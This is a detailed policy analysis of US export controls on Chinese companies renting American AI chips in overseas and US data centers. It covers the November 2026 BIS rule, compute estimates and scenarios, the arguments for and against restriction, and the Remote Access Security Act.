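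This fits ChinaTalk's estimate fairly well, since 13% of 1,026,000 is about 133,000. If 150,000 H100e made up the whole 13%, Chinese companies would be renting about 1.15 million H100e worldwide. The total would be somewhat higher if other companies also rent in the United States.

The 13% figure for the American share is very uncertain. If Chinese companies rent about 890,000 H100e abroad, as ChinaTalk's total implies, ByteDance's range alone would allow an American share anywhere from 3% to 36%. On the central figures, rentals in the United States add only about 8% to the compute that Chinese companies own, while rentals in other countries add almost 50%. The November 2026 rule covers most of the rentals in other countries but none of those in the United States.

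### Projections made before and after the rule

Based on trends before the BIS rule, the Institute for Progress had projected that the computing power Chinese companies rent would nearly triple, from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on the projection, adds that total Chinese compute would reach 8.8 million H100e, with American-designed chips supplying about 65% of it. Renting would then have added 47% to the computing power Chinese companies own, up from about 30%.

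SemiAnalysis still expects growth. Two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) examined its consequences in *No Red Flags*. Rogelberg cites their projection that Chinese hyperscalers will double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029. That is hard to reconcile with the firm's own count of more than $12 billion in delayed or canceled business, unless the analysts expect BIS to grant many licenses or the market to recover after a bad year. A Chinese company can also lease an overseas building and fill it with Chinese chips, which the rule on American chips would not prevent.

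The firm also projects that Chinese spending on compute in "U.S. data center[s]", as Rogelberg describes it, will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. If the Center for Technology and Statecraft is roughly right, this cannot be one year's rent for chips on US soil. At the $3.09 an hour that Datasection's contract implies, renting a Blackwell chip costs about $27,000 a year, so 60,000 of them would cost $1.6 billion and 200,000 would cost $5.4 billion. The projection makes more sense if it covers contracts that run for several years, or American companies' data centers abroad.

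### Two illustrations of what the rule could do

The two calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts. They use ChinaTalk's total and the 13% share for the United States. Both assume that Chinese companies lose access to 80% of the compute they rent abroad and that the number of chips they own stays the same. The remaining 20% covers licensed services, clusters below the threshold, exempt recommender systems and evasion.

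In the first illustration, Chinese companies do not replace the compute they lose. In the second, they rent enough additional compute in the United States to replace half of all their former overseas compute.

| H100e | Before the rule | Most overseas renting ends | Half of it moves to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 1,816,000 | 1,816,000 | 1,816,000 |
| Rented in the United States | 133,000 | 133,000 | 580,000 |
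| Rented abroad | 893,000 | 179,000 | 179,000 |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 2,128,000 | 2,575,000 |
| What renting adds | 56% | 17% | 42% |

If most overseas renting ends, total Chinese compute falls by a quarter. If half of that renting moves to the United States instead, the total falls by 9%, and Chinese companies rent more than four times as much compute there as before.

#### If most overseas renting ends

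The exemption for recommender systems probably would not save much of the lost compute. Corvino estimates that recommendations need about 30,000 (13%) of the 237,000 H100-equivalents that serve Chinese users, and that much of this work runs on other kinds of chips. The share could be larger abroad, where ByteDance has a big video business.

Losing a quarter of the computing power would also affect some organizations more than others. State-linked institutions and smaller companies that use chips inside China would barely be affected, but some developers depend on overseas clusters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to overseas compute, according to 정. That would be consistent with Moonshot doing at least half of its training abroad.

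Some companies would look for other chips. Huawei could not quickly fill the gap, because the chips it makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips that Nvidia ships, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by ServerNews. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle to making more chips. Smuggling might increase instead. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's study, told Rogelberg that smugglers will probably shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as shipments to Southeast Asia become harder.

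The rule may do more to limit future growth than to take away chips that Chinese companies rent now. The Institute for Progress projected that their rented compute would grow from 1 million H100e to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If they instead keep the 1 million they rent now but add no more, and nothing else changes, total Chinese compute at that point would be 7 million H100e rather than 8.8 million, a 20% reduction. There are early signs of such a slowdown. 정 cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Nvidia compute to Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

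*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the US research firm Rhodium Group, models a broader crackdown that covers remote access, smuggling and the licenses for H200 sales. In its model, the crackdown doubles the American lead in 2027, giving the United States 12 times as much compute as Chinese companies can use instead of 6 times. If American compute stays the same, Chinese companies lose half of theirs. That is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate that rented and smuggled chips make up 46% of the total. On the same figures, ending only the renting would widen the lead from 6 times to about 8.

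#### If much of it moves to the United States

Rhodium Group also models a policy under which Chinese companies get their remote access through American hyperscalers. Compute installed in the United States would then be 7 times the compute available to Chinese companies in 2027, falling to 5 times by 2030, or to 3 times if Chinese chip production grows quickly. A chip in Virginia that ByteDance rents would seem to count on both sides, so the American lead would be smaller if it included only the compute that American companies themselves can use.

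Moving half of the overseas rentals to the United States would take about 447,000 H100e, or 179,000 B200s. This is 5% of the 9 million H100e that King considers commercially rentable. But most of those chips are already in use by other customers, and many are outside the United States. Chinese companies would have to wait for new data centers or outbid American developers for existing ones. An American company could free some capacity sooner by taking over a cluster in Johor that ByteDance had to give up and releasing chips in the United States.

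Long contracts would slow the move. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years. Some of them may have to keep paying for Southeast Asian clusters they can no longer use, or argue with the operator about who bears the loss, before they can afford a second contract in the United States.

Chinese companies could afford to rent 179,000 B200s. At $3.09 an hour each, the chips would cost about $4.8 billion a year, less than the $7 billion that ByteDance alone reportedly planned to spend on overseas rentals in 2025. Prices would probably rise if Chinese companies tried to rent that many at once, but the companies with the largest needs could pay more.

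Providers' willingness to serve Chinese customers is a tighter limit. Two small American cloud companies turned Chinese customers away in 2024, when the politics were easier. Nanos and colleagues say suppliers and investors have been backing away from Chinese business since the Megaspeed scandal. A provider that borrows to build a data center needs a customer for several years, and its lenders would have to consider that Congress may pass RASA, which would let BIS forbid the contract. Providers with spare chips can take that risk more easily, so Chinese customers are more likely to get short rentals of existing capacity than new clusters.

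The Chinese government could also stop the move. It has held up imports of the H200 to protect its own chip industry, and it may like its leading AI companies depending on data centers in Virginia even less. A reader of ChinaTalk's first article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are already a bigger barrier to overseas training than distance. Those restrictions would apply equally to Virginia and Johor. But Beijing has let ByteDance and Alibaba train models in Southeast Asia for years, and it wants its companies to keep up with American ones. If it objected specifically to training in the US, smugglers could become the companies' only large source of Nvidia's newest chips.

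## Whether rented access should be restricted

Supporters of restriction see little sense in stopping a Chinese company from buying a chip while letting it use the same chip over a network. That is logically inconsistent, as Tan argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. But the government could also remove the inconsistency by selling the chips. The case for restriction needs four premises:

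1. The chip controls exist to limit what Chinese developers can compute.
2. A rented chip serves those developers about as well as one they own.
3. Restricting rentals would reduce Chinese compute, and not just move it to other chips or places.
4. The gain would outweigh the cost.

### What the chip controls are for

BIS said in 2023 that the controls were meant to limit weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. Limiting compute was a means to that end. Someone can therefore support the chip controls and still think they were not aimed at a Chinese retailer training a shopping assistant.

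There is some reason to cover commercial training even in a control aimed only at weapons, because a capable model has many uses, whoever trained it. The same model can write product descriptions and look for flaws in another country's software. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so the Chinese military can download a model that a commercial company trained.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the controls cannot deprive the Chinese military of much. In May 2026 he said that China has "more than ample" technology for its national security needs (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). This is plausible for running military software, which takes relatively few chips, but less so for training the best models, which takes tens of thousands.

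US officials have also used the controls for other ends. According to Tan, the Trump administration has tried to keep China and other foreign buyers dependent on American technology, and it suspended new export rules partly in exchange for Chinese rare earth minerals. If dependence is the goal, a Chinese company training its models on Nvidia chips in Johor means the policy is working. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) similarly describes the rental route through Malaysia as a system the US government chose for good reasons.

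BIS took its view of cloud computing in 2009, long before anyone trained models on thousands of chips, so it is a little strong to say that it chose to leave rented access unrestricted. But it knew about the gap by late 2023, when it asked the public how to deal with access through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and it left the gap open for three more years apart from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. Tan suspects that BIS left it open strategically, judging that remote access was not yet an imminent threat. BIS now describes large overseas rentals as evasion, so under current policy the controls are meant to limit what Chinese developers can compute.

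### Renting compared with owning

When Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, Senator Katie Britt asked whether a Chinese company using Nvidia chips remotely in Singapore could develop meaningfully different AI capabilities from one that physically had them. "There's largely no difference," Huang replied, according to IANS's *Huang tells Senate there is 'largely no difference'* (2026). He said remote access was "not a loophole of the last policy" but a feature of it, and that the policy "had wisdom in it".

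Huang's answer is believable partly because he was defending the old policy and still conceded one of the main points that its critics rely on. But Britt had asked only about capabilities, and renting differs from owning in several other ways.

Huang is right about training. The customer uploads its data, runs the training and downloads the weights. Tan doubts that individual renters have enough chips to matter, and says the 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech used in Jakarta are orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. They are few by the standards of the leading American developers, but they amount to about 5,750 H100 equivalents, enough to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 20 days.

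The largest rentals are big enough to train very large models. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, calculated that training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the US government then wanted developers to report their work, would take 48,000 H100s running for 60 days. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia could do it in about a month. Stanciuc reported that BIS's review of Chinese rentals in August 2026 came after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn political attention to them.

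For serving users, the value of a rented chip depends on where those users are. For a chatbot with customers in Indonesia, a rented chip in Jakarta is better than an owned one in Shanghai. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread, so restricting rented access only for training would leave Chinese developers much of the benefit.

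Distance is a small disadvantage of renting abroad for users in China. Light in an optical fiber takes about 120 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Virginia and back. That delay is noticeable in a spoken conversation but trivial for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer. It hardly affects training, because the chips exchange their results inside the cluster.

Chinese data rules are a bigger obstacle to training abroad. Companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" or large amounts of personal data out of the country. A developer can train on public web text in Malaysia with little difficulty, but sending millions of Chinese users' conversations there is harder. The obvious solution is to train abroad and serve Chinese users at home. A rented cluster then adds to Chinese compute even if no Chinese user connects to it, because it frees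 domestic chips for other work.

A company that rents computing power has to trust the cloud operator with its code and model weights. Some providers offer confidential computing, which is designed to prevent even the operator from seeing what customers do. Theft of a finished model matters less to a company that plans to publish it, although its training data and unreleased models are still valuable.

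The risk would probably rule out using an American-controlled cluster for secret military work. Tan adds that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, need chips on site. But a developer can train a model on rented chips and later run it on chips it owns.

**Price.** Under the contract for part of Datasection's Osaka site, the rent adds up to the purchase price of the chips after about two years. But an owner also has to pay for the building and electricity, and is left with aging chips when a new generation comes out, so renting is not obviously a bad deal. Chinese companies also can't buy a B200 at the normal price, since their only realistic way to own one in China is to have it smuggled in.

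The largest difference between renting chips and owning them is the risk of losing access. A Chinese company can keep running a chip it has in Shanghai whatever the US government does, but it may lose access to a rented one. Since the November 2026 rule, some operators with Chinese tenants have reportedly been looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have frozen financing for such projects, according to Nanos and colleagues.

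What is a risk for the customer is an advantage for the US government. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan made this the center of their 2023 comment to BIS, which compares the control a government has over sold and rented chips:

| What the government wants to control | Sold chip | Rented chip |
|---|---|---|
| The country that has access | At the first sale, but not after a resale | Yes, if the provider checks its customers |
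| The user | Only the first buyer | Yes, for as long as the contract lasts |
| The use | No | Partly, because the amount of compute indicates the scale of a project |
| Whether the use continues | No | Yes, because the provider can end access at any time |

Heim and Egan concluded that BIS should use this flexibility instead of imposing a ban. Huang's testimony does not contradict them, because although rented and purchased chips do the same computations, a government can cut off access only to the rented ones.

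The comparison shows what providers could do, but they mostly have not done it. BIS told them in 2009 that they did not need to ask about nationality. Huang told the senators that Nvidia has no system for identifying the end users of its chips, and that it is "nearly impossible" for a chip company to know who they are several layers down the supply chain.

Ending access also works only if it happens before the customer downloads the weights of the model it has trained, because after that the customer keeps the model. To stop a training run like V3's on a cluster like INF Tech's, officials would have to notice the run, decide to stop it and act, all within three weeks.

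### Whether restriction would reduce Chinese compute

Renting a cluster in Virginia is the easiest way to replace one in Johor, and the other substitutes are weaker. On the illustrative figures given earlier, if half of the overseas renting moved to the United States, total Chinese compute would fall by 9% rather than about a quarter. Tan expects a rule limited to foreign data centers to push Chinese companies toward US ones, and therefore thinks it makes sense to restrict both at once.

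David Feith put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against about 6.89 million on the American side, in Senate testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents, like the B200, Huawei is making 155,000 to 400,000 H100 equivalents this year. That is between a sixth and just under half of what Chinese companies rent abroad, on ChinaTalk's figures. Most of those chips would have been sold in China anyway, so they cannot also replace lost rentals.

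A Chinese startup that loses access to a rented cluster in Jakarta can rent from Alibaba's cloud in Beijing, but then another customer can't use that capacity. Alibaba could also expand its data centers outside China, but it would need a license to lawfully get Nvidia's newest chips for them, and BIS reviews those applications with a presumption of denial.

In 2023, Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, customers would leave American providers for less regulated ones, and American companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. This was a serious objection to rules that bind only American providers. The November 2026 rule applies to the chips instead, so a Japanese or British operator faces the same threshold as Microsoft.

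Chinese companies already get many chips through smuggling, and losing their rentals would give them a reason to seek more. Nanos and colleagues point out that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap has a legitimate explanation, since China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, about the price of a server full of AI chips.

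From the US government's point of view, a smuggled chip is worse than a rented one because nobody can switch it off. Restricting rented access would do harm if Chinese companies replaced every lost rental with a smuggled chip, but that seems unlikely for now. Suppliers have reportedly stopped shipments to the Southeast Asian countries that most of the smugglers used, and a cluster of 36,000 chips is harder to hide than a few crates of servers. Still, companies would likely replace some rentals this way, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling and inconsistent enforcement by allies among the reasons to doubt that export controls work in the long term.

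The long term is where opponents have their best argument. They say that restriction would push China to make its own chips sooner. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* maintains that the controls since 2022 have bought time but have also created a parallel Chinese industry that depends less on sheer quantities of hardware. Rhodium Group offers a way to see how much this could matter. Its December 2026 scenarios compare installed American compute with the compute available to Chinese companies in 2030:

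| US policy | American lead if Chinese chip production grows slowly | American lead if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American hyperscalers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. But if opponents are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, the relevant comparison is between strict controls with fast growth and permitted renting with slow growth. The US lead in 2030 is 5 times in both cases, so the restriction would have gained nothing by then.

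That is the extreme case, and there are reasons to doubt it. Beijing was pushing for self-reliance while renting was legal, and it held up imports of H200s that the US allowed Chinese companies to buy. More orders from Chinese developers will not quickly end Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Restricting rentals would probably strengthen China's effort somewhat, but not enough to explain the whole difference between slow and fast growth. It would also reduce Chinese compute in the years before 2030, and the dispute over costs and benefits is partly about how much those years matter.

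### What the United States would gain

Restricting compute holds back Chinese developers only if they are short of it. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is the major constraint on their ambitions.

Chinese developers have another shortcut besides renting chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report on Chinese AI models, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can do this by collecting an American model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. Restricting rented chips would not stop that, and it might make the method more attractive, since imitation generally takes less compute than developing the same abilities independently. Restricting rented chips and preventing extraction address different shortcuts,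 so success at one would not make the other pointless.

The value of a delay depends on what AI developers achieve during it. Rhodium Group traces much of the current disagreement to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think this could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage, so even two years of reduced Chinese compute would be very valuable. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang and others regard recursive self-improvement as a normal step in a long process. They think a temporary lead is worth too little to justify the creation of a permanent Chinese chip industry.

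Tan reports that some supporters of restriction also want to protect American AI companies from Chinese competitors who use American chips to catch up. Nvidia answers that access keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. Both arguments may be right, because access can help Nvidia and hurt OpenAI.

### What it would cost

**Lost revenue.** If Chinese companies rent about 893,000 H100e abroad at the rate Datasection's customer pays, they spend almost $10 billion a year. Much of this money goes to foreign operators, who spend a large part of it on American chips. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that limits on remote access would probably also hold back US innovation.

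As long as AI chips are scarce, American companies' losses from a restriction should be modest, because Nvidia and the hyperscalers can sell the same capacity to other customers. Operators in Malaysia and Indonesia have a worse problem because they built sites for specific Chinese tenants, often with borrowed money, and cannot easily move the sites.

**Foreign customers' trust.** The rule may now delay the next chips for a Malaysian bank's local cloud provider, even though the bank has done nothing to concern BIS. Tan warns that such burdens could push Southeast Asian data centers toward Chinese hardware and technical standards. The region's market for data center space is expected to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticizes American policies that assume other governments will readily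 trade sovereignty for access to US-controlled technology.

These governments have few alternatives for now, because China is short of AI chips and has few to export. Their resentment may matter more in five years, if Huawei has chips to offer them. US policy has also become less predictable. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked access to Anthropic's newest models, and foreign companies that saw this may hesitate to depend on any American AI service, regardless of the rules on renting.

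**Ordinary commercial users.** Most cloud customers do not use advanced AI chips. Heim and Egan thought that other work, such as storage and web hosting, probably makes up most cloud use, and they left it out of their proposals. A restriction that covered only controlled chips above a high threshold would not affect a Chinese exporter that hosts its online shop in Virginia. A law that covered cloud services in general would do more harm, as would cautious providers refusing all Chinese customers to avoid having to check them.

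**Visibility.** American intelligence agencies can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to learn about Chinese companies that rent from American cloud providers. The providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, but they have the technical means to do so. Tan calls the value of this visibility an open question.

There is little public evidence that the government has had a clear view of the rentals so far, and BIS was still mapping them in August 2026. The agencies could know more than BIS and would not announce it. But they have less legal power over foreign operators, so the visibility argument is much stronger for renting in Virginia than in Johor.

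Threatening to cut off rented chips could give the United States leverage in negotiations or a crisis. Tan presents the case for saving that threat, which is that the government can cut off access only once, and Chinese companies will stop depending on American clouds afterward. Supporters of restriction reply that renting weakens the leverage the United States gets from licensing chip sales, because Beijing has less reason to bargain for licensed chips while its companies can use better ones abroad.

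BIS used most of its leverage over rented access when it issued the November 2026 rule. It reviews license applications case by case, however, so it can still offer licenses in return for concessions, or refuse them. The view that this leverage can be used only once may therefore be too pessimistic. But BIS can't surprise Chinese companies again, and they will now be slower to rely on any cluster it can restrict.

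China could retaliate if the United States restricted rented access. When the United States extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though Tan notes that American tariffs also played a part. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs. A restriction meant to weaken the Chinese military could therefore slow American weapons production.

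China's official objection is partly about sovereignty. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry complained that Washington was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The United States answers that whoever buys a controlled chip accepts conditions on its use, but this argument is weaker for chips that an operator bought before the conditions existed.

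Chinese state media also present the restrictions as helpful to China. Alongside its article *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), Global Times promoted a commentary headlined "Higher walls, stronger innovation". But Chinese AI companies complain that they lack chips. Both could be right, since a restriction can hurt Alibaba this year and still benefit Huawei over ten years.

### Four possible policies

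The United States could leave renting open, monitor it, bar only military and other listed users, or bar every company headquartered in China. Each policy rests on different assumptions:

| Policy | Who supports it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Leave access open | The Chinese government; Parekh, broadly; Huang, as a defender of the old policy | Commercial renters are not a proper target of the controls, or restricting them costs more than it gains |
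| Monitor it | Contributors to the debate who want customer checks and reporting | The government can recognize a dangerous project and act before it is finished |
| Bar listed users | Heim and Egan, who would also monitor the rest; CSIS analysts | Officials can identify the dangerous users, and other renters do not supply them with models |
| Bar all Chinese-headquartered companies | FDD Action; Senator Tim Scott | Commercial training matters for security, the companies cannot replace most of the compute, and the gain outweighs the cost |

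Huang is hard to place in the table. He told the Senate that changing the old policy would have "some benefits and some dis-benefits", and named "decoupling" of the two countries as the main drawback. But he also called the new policy a step in the right direction.

Monitoring has the widest appeal. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed making cloud providers verify their customers and report them. People can support this policy even if they disagree about how dangerous Chinese AI companies are. But monitoring alone doesn't stop anyone from renting computing power, so it works only if the government is also prepared to cut customers off.

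A ban on listed users would at least have covered iFlytek. The Chinese voice recognition company has been on the Entity List since 2019 for its part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, yet it was able to rent Nvidia A100s after the 2022 controls stopped it from buying them. Reinsch and Putnam, who discuss the case in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, considered controls on end users the most practical option because BIS already has lists, but warned that companies change their names to escape them. A ban also wouldn't stop a listed company from using a model that an unlisted company trained in Malaysia, once the weights are published.

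Heim and Egan rejected a ban on all Chinese companies in 2023 partly because AI models had not yet shown significant national security risks. They expected American developers to encounter such risks first, and said the government could then quickly extend the restrictions beyond listed companies. By June 2026 the Commerce Department considered two American models risky enough to block foreigners from using them. On Heim and Egan's reasoning, the case for a broader restriction is now stronger.

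Politicians often fail to distinguish a ban on Chinese military users from a ban on Chinese developers in general. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Scott, the committee's chairman, objected to Chinese developers in general using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said it "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Almost everyone agrees with Warren's point, but it supports a ban on military users only. Scott's position also depends on the claim that commercial training is a threat.

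FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a statement from a Washington advocacy group, calls for treating cloud access like a physical shipment. Taken literally, this would not be a complete ban, because BIS now reviews H200 sales to China case by case. Equal treatment would let some Chinese companies rent H200s with a license, but not B200s. Tan does not propose a full ban either. He thinks some restriction will eventually be necessary, and would start with strict checks on listed companies and their affiliates and with licenses for clusters large enough to train frontier models.

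Current policy combines the most and least restrictive options in the table. Overseas, BIS requires a license for nearly all large Chinese rentals, which comes close to a ban if it refuses most applications. In the United States, access is open and nobody has to monitor it. If Washington wants to leave one place where Chinese companies can rent, the arguments about visibility and leverage favor its own territory, where it can best watch them and cut them off. But it gets little of that benefit while providers have no duty to find out who their customers are.

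## What it would take to cover data centers in the United States

BIS already has jurisdiction over the chips in a Virginia data center, because the EAR apply to nearly every item in the United States. But it has no transaction to license, since delivering chips to Virginia is not an export and taking on a new customer there is not an in-country transfer. The government would have to control the cloud service itself, and specialists disagree about whether it already has that power.

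### Whether existing law is enough

The more common view is that BIS needs a new law. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes ECRA as authorizing controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Tan writes that BIS has limited tools for data centers in the United States. In a February 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), four advocates of tighter controls told Senate leaders that ECRA does not "explicitly authorize" BIS to regulate remote access.

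The other view relies on a different part of ECRA, which lets the government control certain activities of US persons whether or not they send anyone an item. In 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called this the only way to regulate cloud services under the EAR. It thought BIS arguably had the authority to extend these controls to advanced cloud computing for any user in China. The controls could cover every operator in Virginia, including a Japanese one, but they are weaker abroad, where a foreign provider could avoid them by keeping Americans out of its sales and support teams.

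ECRA limits BIS's power over US persons to particular activities, such as work on nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. The list also included support for foreign military intelligence, a category Congress widened in December 2022 to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". According to CSET, BIS therefore has clear authority to stop US persons from supporting any of these services, even when the EAR do not cover the items involved. In July 2024, BIS proposed rules to use the wider power, but in its May 2025 policy statement on AI training it still mentioned only weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

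An ordinary commercial customer is harder to cover. BIS would have to argue that renting thousands of chips to a Chinese online retailer supports the Chinese military or security services. It made a similar argument in October 2022, when it required US persons to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS cited the risk that weapons programs would use the chips, and the rule applied even to people who supplied nothing the EAR controlled. A cloud provider would find a similar requirement hard to challenge because ECRA exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review. But the provider could point out that Congress's list does not mention commercial AI and that RASA's supporters repeatedly tell Congress that BIS needs more authority.

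BIS could also write to individual companies instead of issuing a rule. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the Commerce Department used such a letter to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. The letter relied on the controls on military-intelligence users and uses, although the restriction applied to foreign nationals worldwide. By the same reasoning, BIS could send Oracle a letter requiring it to get a license before serving ByteDance in Virginia. This would be quick, but it would bind only Oracle and rest on a very broad interpretation of military intelligence.

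Outside export control law, the president can restrict dealings with foreign nationals under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act after declaring a national emergency. Using this law would avoid the dispute over ECRA, but the restriction would depend on an emergency that the president has to renew every year.

BIS can therefore stop American data centers from serving the Chinese military, police and intelligence services by issuing a rule, without a new law. If it wants to require a license to serve ByteDance simply because the company is Chinese, a new law would be a much safer basis.

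### What the Remote Access Security Act would do

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would add remote access to what BIS can control under ECRA. The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill's definition, as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, covers a foreign person's access to an item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The item has to be subject to the EAR, and the user has to be in a different location from the item. This definition covers an engineer in Shanghai who logs in to an H100 in Virginia, and also an engineer at a London bank who does the same.

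The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie infers from this that the bill may not affect every cloud service. The condition would probably not constrain BIS much on AI chips, because the agency has said since 2022 that these chips could help China develop weapons. The wording also seems to allow one determination for all advanced AI chips rather than one for each customer. The condition matters more for ordinary office software, where officials would struggle to identify a serious risk.

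Freshfields adds that the definition requires at least negligence about whether someone is accessing the item remotely. This should protect a company that sells servers more than one that rents them out, because a cloud provider always knows that its customers are remote.

If RASA passed, BIS would still have to write regulations before the law stopped any rentals, because the bill does not say which chips, countries or customers to restrict. BIS might also leave the authority unused for a while, because simply having it could help the United States win concessions from Beijing, as Tan notes.

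Once BIS had written regulations, violations would carry ECRA's penalties. The maximum civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS could pursue foreign companies as well as American ones.

### The House and Senate bills

The Senate bill, S. 3519, is narrower. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists its sponsors as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

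| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection, apparently including finished software | IaaS |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |

The Commerce Control List names the items, including advanced AI chips, that BIS controls for specific reasons. The EAR also cover most ordinary goods not on the list, such as office furniture, but the Senate bill does not cover them.

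IAPS supports the Senate's choice of items but criticizes its definition of cloud services, which would cover only IaaS. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages much of the software, while the customer supplies data and code. A Chinese developer could train the same model on the same chips either way. If BIS restricted only IaaS, customers would have a reason to switch to PaaS, and providers could offer them a managed training service on the same cluster.

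IAPS proposes adding PaaS, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. This would close the gap, but "operate" might cover too much. A customer who sends questions to a finished model offered by a cloud company is arguably operating it, so BIS might gain some control over access to finished models even without the House's broader definition. If Congress wants to cover only customers who train models or run their own, it should say so.

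### Where the bill stands

Freshfields wrote in July 2026 that RASA had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists three export control bills in the text, and RASA is not one of them. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the same three and reports that final votes are expected within days. Those bills restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines abroad, so they would not affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

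Unless the defense bill includes RASA after all, supporters have little time left. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if the Senate hasn't passed RASA by then, the bill lapses and the House will have to pass it a third time. Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, which is fast but which a single senator can block. The Senate Banking Committee, which handles the bill, is due to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17, according to Rogelberg.

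### The remaining gaps

RASA would let BIS close the largest gap, but some of the others need different fixes:

| Gap | Possible fix | Law or rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Renting on US soil | Require a license for remote access | Law for commercial customers; rule for military, security and intelligence users |
| Chinese-owned data centers in the United States | Apply the headquarters test to remote access; restrict chip purchases separately | Law |
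| Rentals below the threshold or spread over several providers | Count chip hours and add up each customer's rentals | Rule abroad; law, then rule, in the United States |
| Hidden ownership | Make providers identify the owners of their customers | Rule abroad; law or emergency powers in the United States |
| Recommender exemption | Limit it to systems the provider runs | Rule |
| Access to finished models | Require a license for the most capable hosted models | Probably law for access; rule for exports of weights |
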